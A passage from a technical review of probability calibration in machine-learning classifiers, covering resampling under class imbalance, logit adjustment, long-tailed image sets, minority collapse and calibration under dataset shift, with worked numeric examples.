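| Death in intensive care, boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 |

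In the sepsis data, the modelled event was survival, the common outcome, so resampling made the models underestimate its probability. Undersampling produced almost the predicted intercept in every row. Oversampling did so in all but the last, where the shift was less than a third of the predicted size, possibly because the boosted trees already fitted much of the training set and repeating cases changed little. Undersampling removes cases, so a flexible model's close fit can't prevent its effect. The data aren't enough to confirm this explanation, and one model in the study, for cardiovascular death, had an intercept of about −3.3 even without resampling.

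Across all datasets, resampling raised the median Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, by 0.029 to 0.080. AUROC changed little, and mostly for the worse. For one random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care, undersampling improved AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 but raised the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. Andersen and colleagues tested only resampling to equal class sizes, and milder resampling should distort the probabilities less.

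Recalibration is less certain to fully undo the harm for flexible models than for logistic regression. According to Andersen and colleagues, standard recalibration did not fully remove the miscalibration in the simulations in *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models* (2025). A plausible reason is that SMOTE's interpolated patients can have combinations of laboratory values that no real patient has. The rare class then looks different in training than in use, so the prior correction is no longer justified.

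### When only the decision matters

Rebalancing is easier to justify when nobody will use the probabilities. At a prevalence of 1%, a classifier that calls every patient healthy is wrong only 1% of the time, so many researchers instead minimise the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates in each class. This classifier's balanced error is 50%. Menon and colleagues explain that the best rule for balanced error is to choose the class under which the input is most likely, regardless of how common the class is. A classifier trained on balanced data does this directly.

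A calibrated classifier can make the same decisions as one trained on balanced data. Logit adjustment does this by subtracting the logarithm of each class's base rate from its logit and picking the class with the largest result. With two classes, this amounts to moving the threshold. At a prevalence of 1%, a threshold of 0.5 after balanced training corresponds to a threshold of 0.01 on the true probability. In the ovarian cancer study, the models trained on the original data found about 30% of the cancers at a threshold of 0.5 and correctly identified 96% of benign tumours. Lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, gave similar results to resampling and keeping 0.5. Across both approaches, sensitivity was 69% to 75% and specificity was 74% to 78%.

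The choice of threshold also reflects a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues give the example of a threshold of 0.1, which accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. Balanced training at a prevalence of 1% implies accepting up to 99. That may be right for a cheap follow-up test and wrong for surgery, whatever the prevalence. Someone with a calibrated model can choose the threshold to suit the treatment and change it later.

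Moving a threshold leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, but rebalancing could still improve it if it led a network to learn better features. The evidence is mixed. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* (2026) cites a study in which resampling increased the apparent discrimination of some algorithms but often produced models that predicted too many events. It also cites a review that found the effects depended on context. Menon and colleagues also build logit adjustment into training by adding the logarithm of each base rate to the logits inside the loss. For a convex problem such as logistic regression, they expect this to give the same solution as adjusting afterwards. A deep network may learn different and possibly better weights.

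Combining remedies can correct for the same imbalance twice. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports this on a version of CIFAR-100 whose most common class has 100 times as many training images as its rarest. With class-balanced sampling, accuracy was 64.3% on the common classes and 18.2% on the rare ones. Adding logit adjustment lowered accuracy on the common classes to 48.7% and raised it on the rare ones to 31.4%, while overall accuracy fell from 45.8% to 45.0%. Logit adjustment without balanced sampling gave 47.2% overall.

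Logit adjustment also depends on calibration, even if the user wants only a decision. Suppose one class is 100 times as common as another, and the correct log-odds of the rare class for some image are −3. Adding ln 100, or 4.6, gives +1.6, so the adjusted rule picks the rare class. An overconfident network whose logits are twice too large gives log-odds of −6, and the adjusted value of −1.4 still favours the common class. Menon and colleagues therefore multiply the adjustment by a tunable factor, which has the same effect on the decision as temperature scaling before the adjustment. A trained network's effective base rates can also differ from the class frequencies in its training set. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates these effective rates from the network's average output and corrects for them instead. Adding this correction to existing methods raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage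 points on two large imbalanced image sets.

### Calibration by true class and by predicted class

The medical results seem to conflict with an older claim by Wallace and Dahabreh (2012), who report in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data* that supervised learning on imbalanced data systematically underestimates the probabilities for cases in the minority class. The apparent conflict depends largely on whether one groups cases by their true class or by the classifier's output.

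In the example with 10,000 patients, the prior correction turns the outputs 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.083 and 0.001, which are both exactly right. Among the 100 patients who have the disease, however, the average predicted probability is only 0.075. The classifier is still calibrated, because most patients with the same scans are healthy. Selecting only the diseased patients uses information that the classifier didn't have.

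Error measures computed within one true class have the same flaw. In the example, the calibrated classifier has a Brier score of 0.86 among the diseased patients and 0.009 over all patients, while the classifier with balanced training has a score of 0.09 in both cases. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues raise this objection to a later paper by Wallace and Dahabreh, which concluded from a lower Brier score in the minority class that undersampling improves probability estimates. They argue that the lower score means only that the predicted probabilities in that class are closer to one.

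A real underestimate does exist in small samples. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, studied events such as wars, which may be thousands of times rarer than non-events, and found that logistic regression can sharply underestimate their probability. The documentation of Zelig, a statistical software package that implements their method, keeps two corrections apart. One is the prior correction, for researchers who deliberately collected more events than a random sample would contain. The other removes a bias that arises from having few events even in a random sample. For a simple model with one predictor, R-bloggers' *Bias Adjustment for Rare Events Logistic Regression in R* gives King and Zeng's approximation for the bias of the intercept,

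$$\frac{\bar\pi - 0.5}{n\,\bar\pi\,(1-\bar\pi)},$$

where $n$ is the number of cases and $\bar\pi$ the share of events. For rare events this is about −1 divided by twice the number of events.

With 20 events among 1,000 cases, the bias in the log-odds is −0.024, which lowers the odds by about 2.4%. With 200 events among 10,000 cases, the event rate is still 2%, but the bias is a tenth as large. Allison (2012) uses these sample sizes in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* to argue that a small number of events causes the problem, rather than rarity alone. Balancing the classes would far overcorrect this bias, since at a 2% event rate it multiplies the odds by 49.

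### How overall ECE hides rare classes

Rare classes have little influence on an overall calibration measure such as the expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images and predicts "lynx" for 10 of them, with a confidence of 0.9, but only 4 of the 10 show a lynx. The gap is 50 percentage points, yet these predictions add only 10/1,000 × 0.5 = 0.005 to the ECE if they don't share their bin with others. In a shared bin, slight underconfidence on common classes could cancel this contribution. Measuring calibration separately for each class would reveal the problem, but only because the gap is so large. If 7 of the 10 predictions had been right, chance could explain the difference from 0.9.

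Grouping images by true class instead of predicted class can make a calibrated network look badly overconfident on rare classes. Suppose 95 pictures of dogs and 5 of wolves all look alike. A calibrated network predicts "dog" with a confidence of 0.95 for all of them. Its accuracy on the wolf pictures is zero, so its confidence there is 95 percentage points too high. Its accuracy on the dog pictures is 100%, so its confidence there is 5 points too low. The two gaps cancel when weighted by the number of pictures, as they must for a calibrated network.

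The 33-percentage-point gap that Zhao and colleagues measured for their reduced classes is of this kind, because they grouped test images by true class. Even a network perfectly calibrated for its training base rates would have shown some of this gap.

### Long-tailed image sets

Many natural image collections have a few common classes and a long tail of rare ones. To study this, researchers remove images from standard datasets so that class sizes fall steadily from the first class to the last, and they measure the imbalance as the ratio of the largest class size to the smallest. At a ratio of 100, the long-tailed version of CIFAR-100 has 500 training images in its largest class and 5 in its smallest.

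Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2021) found in *Improving Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition* that networks trained on long-tailed datasets had a higher ECE and were more overconfident than networks trained on the full, balanced datasets. For one of their 32-layer networks, ECE rose from 27.5% at an imbalance ratio of 10 to 34.2% at 50 and 36.3% at 100, while accuracy fell from 58.5% to 46.0% and 41.2%.

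These comparisons don't isolate the effect of imbalance. The test sets are balanced, so training on a long tail creates label shift, a difference between the base rates in training and testing. The rare classes also have few images, and the whole training set shrinks because only the largest class keeps all its images. A shortage of data made Zhao and colleagues' networks overconfident, and it would have the same effect here. *Towards Calibrated Model for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition from Prior Perspective* (2021) attributes the miscalibration to the label shift.

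Two-stage training partly tests that explanation. The first stage trains the whole network on the long-tailed set. The second freezes the features and adjusts only the last layer, using samples in which all classes are equally common. These base rates match those of the balanced test set, so balanced sampling removes the label shift here, whereas it created one in the medical studies. If label shift were the main problem, the second stage should improve calibration.

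On ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed version of ImageNet with 5 to 1,280 images per class, retraining the last layer of a 50-layer network lowered the ECE from 13.7% to 9.0%. A variant that only rescales each class's weights lowered it to 4.9%. Accuracy rose by about five percentage points in both cases. The results on CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 100 were the opposite. All the networks in the table used mixup in the first stage, and the first row comes from *Towards Calibrated Model for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition from Prior Perspective*.

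| Second stage | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 10.8% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced samples | 45.1% | 13.8% |
| Class weights rescaled on balanced samples | 44.2% | 22.5% |
| Zhong and colleagues' full method | 47.0% | 4.8% |

With the right base rates, the networks became more accurate but were still badly calibrated, so label shift can't be the whole explanation. The frozen features come from a network that may have memorised the five images of a rare class, and balanced sampling repeatedly shows those images to the last layer.

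Zhong and colleagues' own method supports this reading. Its main new component, label-aware smoothing, lowers the training target for the true class more when that class is common than when it is rare. At an imbalance ratio of 100, the target was 0.6 for the most common class and 0.9 for the rarest. They compared it with weighting the loss by class, which gave an accuracy of 44.3% and an ECE of 20.2%. A weighted loss is still lowest at infinitely large logits, whereas smoothing moves the minimum to finite logits. As with focal loss, however, the improvement alone doesn't prove that memorisation was the cause.

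They smooth the common classes more because they observed predicted probabilities near one for those classes and a wider spread for the rare ones. In their account, common classes end up with longer weight vectors, and hence larger logits, because they have more training examples. But this depends on the optimiser. In Menon and colleagues' experiments on long-tailed CIFAR sets, more frequent classes had longer weight vectors under gradient descent with momentum. Under Adam, the length was either unrelated to class frequency or fell as frequency rose.

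Zhong and colleagues consider common classes the most overconfident, whereas Zhao and colleagues found the larger gap in the small classes. The way of grouping may explain the difference. Suppose the network that learned from 95 dogs and 5 wolves is tested on 100 similar-looking pictures, 50 of each animal. It predicts "dog" with a confidence of 0.95 every time and is right half the time. All the errors are wolves mistaken for dogs, so the overconfidence appears in the common class when the pictures are grouped by predicted class, but in the rare class when they are grouped by true class.

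Training on long-tailed data can make a network underconfident rather than overconfident. On iNaturalist 2018, a collection of 437,500 photographs of 8,142 species, rescaling the class weights after mixup training gave an ECE of 9.4%, and Zhong and colleagues' full method gave 7.7%. Both networks were underconfident. Retraining the last layer gave an ECE of 1.8% at almost the same accuracy.

Prior correction is also less reliable for classes with few training examples. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that logit adjustment assumes $P(x \mid y)$, the distribution of inputs within each class, is the same in training and testing. This may hold for the true distribution of images, but five photographs of a species can't represent its full variety. A network trained on them has a poor estimate of $P(x \mid y)$ for that species, and correcting the base rate doesn't improve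 that estimate.

### When rare classes become indistinguishable

Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, describe one way imbalance can harm rare classes even on the training images. They model only the network's last layer, which has one weight vector per class, and treat each training image's features as variables that training can set freely. To represent weight decay, they limit the average squared length of the weight vectors and of the features.

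If all classes have equally many images, the loss is lowest when their weight vectors point as far apart as possible. Fang and colleagues consider a few large classes of equal size and a few small ones. As the ratio between the two sizes grows, the weight vectors of the small classes move closer together, and at some finite ratio they become identical. They call this minority collapse. It happens because the large classes contribute nearly all of the loss, so when the total length of the weight vectors is limited, separating the large classes from each other reduces the loss most. Fang and colleagues found the finite threshold by solving the model numerically, and their proof covers only the limit of an infinite ratio.

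They then looked for the effect in real networks by training two types of CNN for 350 epochs on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with some classes cut down in size. The angles between the weight vectors of the small classes fell to zero at large ratios of large to small class size, and the threshold was close to the predicted one. In a further experiment, the large classes grew while each small class kept the same five or six images. Accuracy on the small classes had fallen by the time the ratio reached 1,000.

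Classes with the same weight vector have the same logit for every input, so the network always gives them equal probabilities. If three classes collapse in this way, none can have a probability above one third. This is very different from the confident errors of a memorising network, and it isn't necessarily miscalibration. If the three classes are equally common, their equal probabilities can be correct on average. However, the network no longer distinguishes between the classes, which increases refinement error.

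Collapse also prevents a network from memorising its training set, because the network cannot correctly label images from classes it can't tell apart. Weight decay makes collapse possible by limiting the weights, and in Fang and colleagues' model a tighter limit causes collapse at a smaller imbalance ratio. The strong weight decay that improved calibration in Guo and colleagues' experiments could therefore harm rare classes in an imbalanced set, with little effect on overall ECE.

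### Why rare examples may require memorisation

Strong regularisation has another drawback for rare cases because it limits memorisation. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that on long-tailed data, a learner may have to memorise labels to come close to the best possible accuracy. He thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of data on rare and atypical cases, and that label noise matters less.

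The tail here includes rare kinds of image within a class, such as a bird photographed from below in fog. Suppose 1,000 such kinds each account for one image in 10,000, and the training set has 10,000 images. About 370 kinds will appear in it exactly once, and together they make up 3.7% of future images. The single training example of each of these kinds is the only direct evidence of its right label. A network that ignores isolated examples when they conflict with the rest of the data may get many of those future images wrong. If the tail were short, such kinds would make up a negligible share of future images, and ignoring them would add almost no errors.

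The network can't distinguish useful rare examples from useless ones, so training memorises both. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, describes mislabelled and low-quality images as indistinguishable in this respect from rare images that help with at least one test case. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorisation may reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory's assumptions apply to typical datasets. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a network with new combinations of rare features.

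Feldman's argument concerns the predicted label and doesn't require any particular confidence. Suppose four in five of the isolated examples have the right label for their kind, and the fifth is mislabelled. A network that gives new images of each kind the memorised label will be right about 80% of the time, so it would be calibrated with a confidence of 0.8. But training doesn't hold the confidence at 0.8, because the logits keep growing on every training example the network fits, including the mislabelled ones. High accuracy on rare cases may therefore require memorisation, but the overconfidence comes from the loss and could be corrected without giving up the memorised labels.

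## Why calibration fails when the data change

Label shift changes how common the classes are. The images themselves can also change while the classes stay equally common, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner or a camera lens gets dirty. Researchers call the data that a classifier learned from the source and the changed data the target. The effect on calibration depends on whether inputs still have the same relation to their labels. (Inputs that belong to no known class are a separate problem.)

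### New inputs, same relation to the label

Covariate shift is a change in which inputs occur while the relation of input to label stays the same. In symbols,

$$P_T(x) \neq P_S(x), \qquad P_T(y \mid x) = P_S(y \mid x),$$

where $S$ stands for the source and $T$ for the target.

A model that outputs the true class probabilities for every input stays calibrated under covariate shift. When it gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, the true probability is also 0.7, so 70% of the target inputs with that prediction are cats, whatever mix of inputs the target data contain. A harder mix lowers the model's confidence and accuracy by the same amount.

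A model that is calibrated only on average can become miscalibrated under covariate shift. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.80 on every photograph, but gets 90% of bright photographs and 70% of dim ones right. If the source data have equal numbers of both, it is right 80% of the time and therefore calibrated. If 90% of the target photographs are dim, it is right only 72% of the time and overconfident by eight percentage points, even though its accuracy on each kind is unchanged. If 90% were bright, it would be underconfident by the same amount, so covariate shift alone doesn't imply overconfidence.

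Importance weighting can correct this kind of error without any target labels. It weights each labelled source example by how much more common such inputs are in the target:

$$w(x) = \frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}.$$

In the example, bright photographs get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and dim ones a weight of 1.8. The weighted accuracy on the source is (0.2 × 0.9 + 1.8 × 0.7)/2 = 0.72, which is the accuracy on the target. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) applies such weights to Platt scaling and temperature scaling. In practice, the weights have to be estimated from unlabelled images, and any errors in them carry over to the calibration.

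*Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021) states that the method requires any input that can occur in the target to be possible in the source too. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) adds that the weights must be bounded, which they may not be. It therefore trains the network to produce similar features for source and target images.

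If the source data contain no heavily blurred photographs, reweighting the data cannot show how often the network is right on such photographs. Training doesn't determine the network's output on those photographs either. A network could give the true probability for every source image and still give badly wrong probabilities for blurred ones, even though blur leaves the correct labels unchanged.

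### A feature loses its relation to the label

If the relation between features and labels changes, even the best possible source model fails. Suppose a classifier distinguishes cows from camels, which are equally common, using the animal's shape and the background. The shape indicates the right animal in 75% of source images, and the background in 90%, because most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The two features are independent given the class.

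By Bayes' rule, the odds from independent features multiply. The shape contributes odds of 3 to 1 and the background 9 to 1. If both suggest the same animal, the odds are 27 to 1, a probability of 0.964. If they disagree, the animal the background suggests has odds of 9 to 3, or 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. The best source classifier therefore always predicts the animal the background suggests, and the shape affects only its confidence.

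The features agree in 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 70% of source images. The mean confidence is 0.7 × 0.964 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.90, which equals the accuracy. Now suppose the target images come from zoos, where the background suggests the right animal only half the time.

| Features | Confidence | Share of source | Source accuracy | Share of target | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 0.964 | 70% | 96.4% | 50% | 75% |
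| Disagree | 0.750 | 30% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| All images | | | 90% | | 50% |

The mean confidence on the target is 0.5 × 0.964 + 0.5 × 0.75, or about 0.86, while the accuracy is 0.50. The classifier is overconfident by 36 percentage points, although it was perfectly calibrated on the source. This happens even though it had unlimited data and memorised nothing, and the base rates are the same on the source and the target.

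A misleading background looks as decisive as a reliable one, so confidence hardly falls. For each percentage point of reliability the background loses, accuracy drops by one point but mean confidence drops by only about 0.11 points, and only because the features conflict more often.

This is not covariate shift, because the probability of the label given the input changes. A camel-shaped animal on grass is a camel 25% of the time in the source and 75% of the time in the target. A classifier that used only the shape would have a confidence and an accuracy of 0.75 on both. It would do worse than the best source classifier on the source but much better on the target.

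### Shifted versions of ImageNet

Researchers study these changes with several alternative test sets for networks trained on ImageNet.

| Test set | Images |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Original test photographs with artificial blur, noise, fog and other corruptions at five intensities |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, collected by a procedure close to the original one |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes |
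| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that a 50-layer residual network misclassified |

The four sets test different kinds of shift. ImageNet-C changes only the picture and keeps the label, so many papers call it covariate shift. ImageNet-V2, on which Singh and colleagues tested their regularised networks, has the mildest shift. ImageNet-R removes the usual colours and textures, so a network that relies on them may fail for the same reason as the cow and camel classifier.

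Results on ImageNet-A need more care because its images were chosen for being misclassified by a network. A perfectly calibrated network that assigns a confidence of 0.9 to each of 1,000 images gets about 100 of them wrong. On a test set of only those 100 images, its accuracy is zero but its confidence is still 0.9. Some of the overconfidence on ImageNet-A must come from this selection, especially for networks that make similar mistakes to the one used to choose the images.

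### Calibration as corruption increases

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of methods under such shifts. They trained 20-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer ones on ImageNet, then corrupted each test set in 16 ways at five intensities. Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method as the corruption increased.

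The table gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of ECE over the corrupted versions. Dropout here means switching off random parts of the network at prediction time and averaging many outputs. The ensemble averages the probabilities of ten networks that started from different random weights.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 5.7%, 12.7%, 28.8% | 5.7%, 10.2%, 16.4% |
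| Temperature scaling | 2.2%, 4.9%, 18.0% | 3.1%, 7.2%, 12.9% |
| Dropout | 2.1%, 3.4%, 17.4% | 1.7%, 4.3%, 10.9% |
| Ensemble | 3.1%, 3.7%, 11.0% | 2.2%, 3.2%, 5.3% |

Temperature scaling, fitted on uncorrupted images, still helped on most corrupted ones. But its advantage was limited where the corruption did most damage, and on CIFAR-10 it was better than the ensemble at the lower quartile but clearly worse at the upper one. The best method on the original data was therefore not always the best on shifted data. In a more extreme case, on the handwritten digits of MNIST, a method that learns a distribution over the weights had the lowest accuracy on the original digits but gave the best probabilities once the digits were strongly rotated or displaced.

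Greater capacity doesn't seem to explain the ensemble's advantage. Under medium and strong corruption, networks with twice as many filters were no more accurate or better calibrated than the originals, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger one. These results established the view that calibration on the original data doesn't guarantee calibration after a shift. But they come from residual networks of a mid-2010s design and may not hold for more recent families.

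### Clouds, noise and blur in satellite images

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) measured ECE and the signed gap for 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. Eight had been pretrained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters. The researchers left the encoders unchanged and trained a linear classifier on the features for each of four sets of satellite and aerial images. They then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images, at severities from 1 to 5.

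| Test images | Mean accuracy, all encoders | ECE, satellite pretraining | ECE, photograph pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 84% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| Blur, severity 3 | 66% | 17% | 7% |
| Blur, severity 5 | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| Clouds, severity 3 | 34% | 40% | 24% |
| Clouds, severity 5 | 15% | 56% | 39% |
| Noise, severity 3 | 15% | 69% | 43% |
| Noise, severity 5 | 8% | 74% | 55% |

The signed gap was positive for almost every encoder and grew with severity. Some of the accuracy loss was unavoidable, since at severity 5 clouds cover the whole image and may hide the ground. But the classifiers stayed confident, when they could still have been calibrated by giving probabilities close to the base rates.

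The encoders' calibration on unaltered images barely predicted their calibration on cloudy ones. Lehmann and colleagues compared rankings of the encoders using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between unaltered images and images with clouds of severity 3, $\tau$ was 0.39 for accuracy but only 0.07 for ECE. Sampling noise probably lowered the $\tau$ for ECE, because the encoders' ECE on unaltered images ranged only from 2.0% to 6.4%, and three of the four test sets had about 1,000 images each, too few to rank such small values reliably.

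Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite-pretrained encoders were more overconfident because their features changed too little under corruption. On a scale where 1 means the arrangement of images in feature space is unchanged, these encoders scored about 0.82 under corruption and the photograph-pretrained ones about 0.61. Their confidence also fell less on images whose features had moved further. About 14% of their predictions were wrong with a confidence above 0.9 even though the features had moved more than the median distance, compared with 6% for the photograph-pretrained encoders.

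This evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. One satellite-pretrained encoder, Panopticon, had features that changed little but was the least overconfident by this last measure. The two groups also differ in architecture, size and training recipe. For example, pretraining on ordinary photographs often includes artificially blurred and recoloured images, which could teach an encoder to handle corruption.

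The overconfidence also made it harder to filter out errors. On unaltered images, discarding the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence raised accuracy on the rest. As the corruption increased, this gain shrank to nothing, and for a few encoders discarding those predictions slightly lowered accuracy.

### Why the old temperature no longer fits

Temperature scaling matches confidence to accuracy on the data used to fit the temperature. If a shift lowers accuracy without a corresponding fall in confidence, the new data need a higher temperature. The old temperature may still help, depending on the error it was correcting.

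Suppose a shift lowers the accuracy of two binary classifiers from 90% to 70% but leaves their logits unchanged. The first classifier was overconfident on the source data, and the second was underconfident.

| Network | Original confidence | Source temperature | Confidence after scaling | Target gap without scaling | Target gap with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident on source | 0.98 | 1.8 | 0.90 | +0.28 | +0.20 |
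| Underconfident on source | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.90 | +0.10 | +0.20 |

Scaling helps the first network because its temperature is above 1, which lowers confidence, though by too little. It harms the second because its temperature is below 1, which raises confidence and removes the underconfidence that would have partly offset the drop in accuracy. Both networks end up overconfident by 20 percentage points.

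This would explain why the old temperature sometimes helps and sometimes does harm. It usually helped Ovadia and colleagues' image classifiers. But they also tested a network that predicted clicks on online advertisements, simulating a shift by replacing some feature values with random ones, and there scaling raised the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%. The network had seen each training example only once, so it had little opportunity to memorise them and may have been slightly underconfident to begin with.

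Lehmann and colleagues fitted a temperature for each encoder on 400 unaltered images per dataset. At cloud severity 3, temperature scaling raised the average ECE of the satellite-pretrained encoters from 40.0% to 40.3% and that of the photograph-pretrained ones from 24.1% to 25.1%. Individual encoders changed much more. Scaling lowered ECE by 6.6 percentage points for the satellite-pretrained Prithvi and raised it by 6.9 points for the photograph-pretrained Swin-Tiny, which had been the best calibrated encoder at that severity before scaling. At severity 1, scaling lowered Swin-Tiny's ECE by 1.1 points, as one would expect if its temperature was below 1.

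A temperature fitted on labelled target data does better but may still fail to restore calibration. The cow and camel classifier was calibrated on the source, so its source temperature is 1. The temperature with the lowest cross-entropy on the target is about 5.3. This lowers the two confidences to 0.65 and 0.55, but the accuracies are 75% and 25%. Because the background is no longer informative, the classifier needs to change its predictions when the features disagree, and temperature scaling can't do that.

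### Lowering confidence in advance

If shifts usually cause overconfidence, making a network less confident than its accuracy on the source data justifies should help after a shift. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this from 420 networks and eight tasks with natural rather than artificial shifts. The tasks included grading eye disease with different equipment, detecting tumours in tissue with a different stain, and identifying animals from cameras in new places. In half of the tasks the base rates also changed, so the results combine several kinds of shift.

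One of the most reliable methods for a single network was to fit the temperature on source images plus a small number of unrelated pictures of textures, about a tenth as many. The textures belong to none of the classes, so the researchers gave them equal target probabilities for every class. A two-class example shows the effect. Suppose a network has the same confidence on all images, with 1,000 source images of which it gets 90% right, and 100 textures with a target of 0.5. The best single confidence is then

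$$\frac{1000 \times 0.9 + 100 \times 0.5}{1100} = 0.864.$$

The network becomes underconfident by nearly four percentage points on the source. If its accuracy falls to 80% after a shift, it is overconfident by about six points instead of ten.

Adding textures improved calibration on shifted data in all eight tasks, even for medical images that look nothing like textures. In several tasks it also made calibration worse on source data, as the example would suggest. A more complex method designed for calibration under shift did no better than temperature scaling when both used textures.

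The choice of training loss can also improve calibration on shifted data. For networks trained from scratch and not recalibrated afterwards, combining label smoothing with a term that rewards spreading probability over the classes gave the lowest ECE on shifted data in seven of the eight tasks. In two of them, the ECE was roughly half that of ordinary cross-entropy. This fits Singh and colleagues' results with label smoothing on ImageNet-V2. After recalibration, no training loss was consistently better than cross-entropy.

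Lehmann and colleagues found the same trade-off when they replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a model that averages over many possible functions. The change roughly halved ECE under heavy clouds but tripled it on unaltered images, from 3.6% to 10.8%. A fixed reduction in confidence suits only one size of shift, and the user normally doesn't know that size in advance.

Averaging the predictions of an ensemble lowers confidence on images where its networks disagree. If one network gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, and another gives the reverse, their average is 0.5 for each. Networks that agree on familiar images may disagree on changed ones, so averaging can lower confidence mainly where the data have changed. Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three networks were better calibrated than single networks on both source and shifted data. They also got better results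 from fine-tuning large pretrained networks than from training from scratch.

In these ensembles, scaling each network before averaging worked best on shifted data, while scaling the average often worked best on source data. Adding textures often made calibration worse. A plausible reason is that averaging calibrated networks makes the ensemble slightly underconfident on source data, which offsets some of the overconfidence caused by the shift. Scaling the average would remove this underconfidence, and adding textures would increase it too much.

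Disagreement between networks can't reveal an error that they all share. Every network trained on the source images of cows and camels would learn to rely on the background, so they would all be confidently wrong on the same images. Lehmann and colleagues' ensembles had a related limitation, because the five linear classifiers in each shared an encoder. They gave only partial improvements under clouds, and large errors remained.

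### Calibration in several domains at once

Data from several sources can show which features are unreliable. Suppose the background suggests the right animal 90% of the time in one region and 80% in another. A classifier that relies on the background and learns from equal numbers of images from both regions will be about 85% confident. It is calibrated on the combined data, but its confidence is too low in the first region and too high in the second.

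| Features | Confidence | Accuracy, first region | Accuracy, second region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 0.944 | 96.4% | 92.3% |
| Disagree | 0.654 | 75.0% | 57.1% |

Recalibrating the outputs cannot fix this, because a confidence of 0.654 would have to become 0.750 in one region and 0.571 in the other. A classifier that uses only the shape has a confidence of 0.75 and is right 75% of the time in both regions.

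Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, turn this observation into a criterion. They consider two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and a classifier $f$ that outputs the probability of class 1. It is calibrated on multiple domains if

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X) = \alpha,\, E = e] = \alpha$$

for every output $\alpha$ and every training domain $e$. A classifier that meets this condition has outputs that mean the same thing in every training domain. Conversely, if each output corresponds to the same frequency of class 1 in all the domains, a single recalibration makes the classifier calibrated in all of them without raising its squared error in any.

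They analyse a problem with the same structure as the cow and camel example. Its two training domains differ only in how reliable the second feature is. Penalising calibration error in each domain leads to the best classifier that ignores this feature, provided that training also requires accuracy, which rules out a constant output of 0.5.

Their main theorem extends the result to many features. Some features have the same distribution within each class in every domain, and the rest are unstable. If a linear classifier is calibrated in enough training domains, it must give every unstable feature a weight of zero, and is then also calibrated in new domains. This requires more than twice as many training domains as unstable features, so ten unstable features would need at least 21 domains. The domains must also differ in sufficiently varied ways.

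The other assumptions are demanding. The features must be normally distributed within each class, the data must be unlimited, and there must be no hidden variables. Each class must also have the same base rate in every domain, but base rates often differ between hospitals. Wald and colleagues regard the theory as motivation for their method rather than a full justification.

They fine-tuned the top layers of networks with a penalty on calibration error in each training domain. For classifying land use in satellite images, accuracy in the worst unseen region rose from 32.6% to 44.2%, with standard deviations below two percentage points over four runs. For tumour detection at an unseen hospital, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 75.8%, but the original networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.4 points, so this gain is much less certain.

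They also trained 300 networks on digits whose colour was a misleading clue. Networks with a lower average ECE across the training domains were more accurate on digits with the colours reversed, with a correlation of −0.92. These experiments support the claim that calibration in several domains discourages reliance on unstable features. But they measure accuracy in new domains, so they don't directly show that the networks' confidences are calibrated there.

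## High confidence on inputs unlike the training data

A classifier of cats and dogs may receive a photograph of a teapot, or an image of random noise. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution, a term that covers two different properties. An input may belong to none of the known classes, and it may lie far from all the training data. A handwritten letter given to a classifier of handwritten digits belongs to no known class, but it looks much like the training images. A photograph of a cat with every pixel value multiplied by 100 still represents a cat, but as a list of numbers it is far from every training image. (The term also covers changed images of known classes, such as blurred ones, which still have a correct answer.)

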